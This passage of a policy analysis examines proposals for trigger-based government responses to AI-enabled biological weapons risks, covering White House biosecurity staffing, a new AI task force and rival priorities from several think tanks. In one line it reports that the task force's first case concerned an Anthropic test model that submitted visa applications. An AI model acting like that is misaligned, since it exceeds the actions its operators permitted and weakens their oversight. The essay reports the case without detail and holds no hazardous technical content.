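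### Whether the measures come before or after the sign

Panjabi's article supports two readings. Governments might be meant to build the measures now, or to make them compulsory only once a sign appears.

Panjabi's description of his method suggests waiting for a trigger before acting. He introduces his triggers as what he is watching for "and what each should set off", so each measure would come after the event that sets it off.

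On balance, Panjabi's wording favours building the individual measures now, even though the word "trigger" implies waiting. He contrasts red-teaming with "voluntary company disclosures", which makes sense only if red-teaming, like disclosure, is a way of finding something out. He writes that screening "should be expanded" and complains that the Senate bill on it hasn't moved since January, which would be odd if he wanted the expansion to wait for proof. He also wants to reduce the risk "while that is still possible".

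Waiting would also be circular, because no one would build the tools that reveal a sign until someone had seen the sign. If observers notice a share d of the events, the average number of events up to and including the first one they notice is

1 / d

Suppose providers would recognise 2% of dangerous AI-designed orders without tracing tools and 50% with them. On average, the trigger would fire on the 50th such order without the tools and on the second with them.

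Hearing nothing would also be less reassuring without the tools. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that someone placed such an order in the past year. If no provider has reported one, the probability falls to

(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 9.8%

without tracing tools, and to about 5.3% with them. Officials with no tools could easily mistake a year without reports for a year without events.

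Building everything now would leave the triggers with nothing to set off. Panjabi could keep his method by adding a stronger step to each pairing. For example, testers would examine models from now on, and the agreed sign would require developers to hold back any model that helped novices as much until they had shown that its safeguards worked. Toolmakers would start marking their output now, and a dangerous order would lead to restrictions on the tool behind it. Providers would screen everyone's orders now, and proof that experience mattered less would lead to stricter checks on customers. His wording allows this, but he doesn't propose it.

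### Signs that come too late

By the time the order trigger was met, someone would already have a dangerous design and would have tried to get it made. It would be a near miss if the provider refused the order, but an incident if the sequence had already gone through an automated laboratory. The urgent response to an incident would be an investigation, since new rules might prevent only later cases.

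The expert-judgment trigger could give an earlier warning because testers can look for the sign before anyone misuses a model. Officials lose this advantage if they wait for a real case.

The experience trigger is likely to take the longest to meet, because Panjabi asks for "proof" that AI has reduced the need for experience but for "evidence" that it has stood in for expert judgment. The stricter standard also means fewer false alarms.

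A sign is early enough only if

time from sign to harm > time to confirm the sign + time to respond

If confirming a sign took as long as the novice trial by Hong and colleagues, and responding took as long as the federal DNA screening policy, a government would need more than three years' warning. But a government can respond quickly when it already has the power to act, as the Commerce Department did in June when its order to Anthropic took effect within hours. Agreeing in advance does little to speed up confirmation, but probably the best practical argument for triggers is that it could save most of the months that governments spend arguing about the response.

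The sign in the Cambodian case was also late, since sustained transmission between people means a pandemic may have begun. It was still a reasonable choice because vaccines and treatments save lives even after a virus starts spreading. Red-teaming and DNA screening are meant to stop something from being made, so they need an earlier sign.

### The White House's capacity to act

Panjabi's 2023 decision depended on a team that had already thought about the problem. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biosecurity, according to the former officials who spoke anonymously for the report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That number fell quickly after Trump returned to office in 2025, and at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity.

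The pandemic preparedness office and the National Security Council's biosecurity directorate were both empty after senior official Gerald Parker resigned in July 2025, Think Global Health reported. The administration revived the pandemic office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. The office had two employees in 2026, down from 15 in 2024, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Reorganisations also broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

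The former officials described a series of stand-ins, including a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and a junior fellow without a security clearance. Someone without a clearance couldn't read a classified test result to decide whether it met a trigger.

The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* is less critical of the reorganisation. The think tank, which now hosts Panjabi's Commission, points out that the administration moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, where other biodefense work already was, and that presidents have arranged these duties differently for a century. But it agrees that too few people are left to do the work. The merger makes sense in principle, since one office could compare all the evidence, but it achieves little if hardly anyone works there.

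A White House official told the Post that the Biden-era screening policy had been inadequate despite the number of people who worked on it. The stricter policy of November 2026 gives that reply some support, but it came 15 months late, and triggers are supposed to prevent such delays.

By August 2026 there were signs of renewed effort. OpenAI had recently held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, and Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health department official. But CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds a "near absence" of people working where government and business meet, even though it calls partnerships with business the key feature of the American response. Funding is also a constraint. Federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024, and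 the administration had proposed further cuts, according to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that now oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Trump said it would consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The next day, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. The task force adopted a charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

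The task force could become the body that declares a trigger met. Clayton has access to intelligence that a scientific panel would lack, and the task force is already setting up a system for companies to report incidents. It has also commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers. That report will include a section on "biosecurity and dual-use applications", which could recommend what signs should count as a trigger and who should judge whether they have appeared.

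There are also reasons to doubt it. None of the four leaders trained in biology or medicine, and Stan reports that their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The administration also prefers persuasion to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the accord. If the task force works the same way, it could declare a trigger met but would then have to ask companies to respond.

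The Atlantic Council wants to put the national security adviser in charge of biodefense, with a larger staff. This would recreate the arrangement Panjabi worked under in 2023. The Council also wants an update of the national biodefense strategy, last revised in 2022. The strategy would be a natural place to record agreed signs and responses. But a president can change a strategy, and staff often leave when the president does, so an agreement meant to last for years probably needs to be written into law.

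### Priorities that don't depend on a sign

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Panjabi's article by early December 2026. But other specialists had already set different priorities, most of which are compatible with triggers.

RAND recommends layered prevention now. In August it published nine measures, which Owens (2026) describes in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. They would control access to dangerous information and materials, look for early signs of misuse and deter people from attempting it. The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Panjabi says much the same about the laboratory barrier, but Guerra treats it as a reason to build defences without waiting for a threshold to be crossed.

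RAND would also protect some biological data, which Panjabi's list leaves out. Guerra suggests tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the datasets with the most potential for misuse. A trigger would work poorly for protecting data, because no one can recall a dataset once people have downloaded it. The objection is that open data has been very good for medicine, and each restriction slows someone's research.

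Acting without a trigger conflicts with having triggers only if governments use the lack of a warning sign as an excuse to do nothing. The less harm a measure would do in a false alarm, the less reason to wait for a sign. DNA screening, at perhaps 60 cents an order, is probably a small enough burden to adopt now. Holding back a major AI model is a much larger burden, so it is better suited to a trigger.

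NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* also favours early prevention, including built-in screening and controlled access for biological design tools. It calls for national institutes for AI safety and biosecurity, which could take on the unassigned job of deciding whether a trigger has been met.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Belfer Center published in August, has separate chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser. The framework also covers prevention, but its title emphasizes surviving an attack well enough to make one pointless. Better detection would help against a natural outbreak or an accident as much as an attack, and no one would have to prove that AI was involved. The Belfer Center warns elsewhere that health systems often identify a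 threat only after it has begun to spread, and suggests monitoring wastewater and air and sequencing more samples.

Resilience is the best protection against a trigger that fires late or never. It also needs triggers, since someone must decide which wastewater reading justifies an emergency response. The two approaches may compete for money and staff. Deterrence has limits because the prospect of being identified is likely to worry a government more than an individual who has already accepted the consequences.

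*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, calls for more attention to laboratory accidents. GovAI argues that AI will lead more people to attempt more ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and those working in poorly equipped laboratories on the margins of existing safety rules. It considers accidents more frequent than deliberate misuse but usually less harmful, and presents biosafety as a complement to biosecurity.

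Panjabi's expert-judgment trigger doesn't mention intent, so a well-meaning hobbyist who used AI to solve a difficult laboratory problem could set it off. In that case, training, inspection or access to a properly equipped laboratory would do more good than red-teaming the model. The agreed action should therefore depend on who met the trigger as well as on what the AI did.

Others want to use AI for defence. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Lloyd, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can expand the solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity. The Pentagon is already using AI to analyse billions of variations on antibodies, and OpenAI wants to give officials a special version of its model, called Rosalind, for biological defence.

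This priority is the most likely to conflict with triggers, because restricting a model's biological abilities also restricts the people using it to develop treatments. Anthropic faced this problem in August, when its Claude model designed proteins that attached to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Owens reports that the company does not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model. If a trigger led to wider restrictions, the agreement would need to specify in advance which defenders kept their access. It can't rely on better defences to make restrictions unnecessary. According to the Post, RAND concluded that attackers have a significant advantage and can keep trying, while defenders have to deal with every attempt.

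Beliefs about AI could also be dangerous whether or not they are true. A warning that AI has made biological weapons easy to build might encourage someone to try, and a public announcement that a trigger had been met would be an especially credible warning. Panjabi's signs at least concern demonstrated abilities, so officials would make fewer alarming announcements than if they reacted to every troubling answer from a chatbot. They could also announce the response while keeping the details of the evidence secret, but outsiders would find it harder to check the decision.

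Some scientists doubt that AI adds much to the risk. The Post reports that experts disagree about how serious the danger is and how soon it might arrive. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks said that "the ultimate fears are a ways out" and that this leaves time to prepare. The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI did not clearly help novices finish the work, gives the doubters some support, though only for models from mid-2025.

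Doubters have more reason to object to expensive prevention now than to triggers, and some might accept an agreement on triggers for the reason Karnofsky gave about if-then commitments in general. They would have good reason to refuse if a trigger were worded so loosely that another rise in written test scores could meet it.
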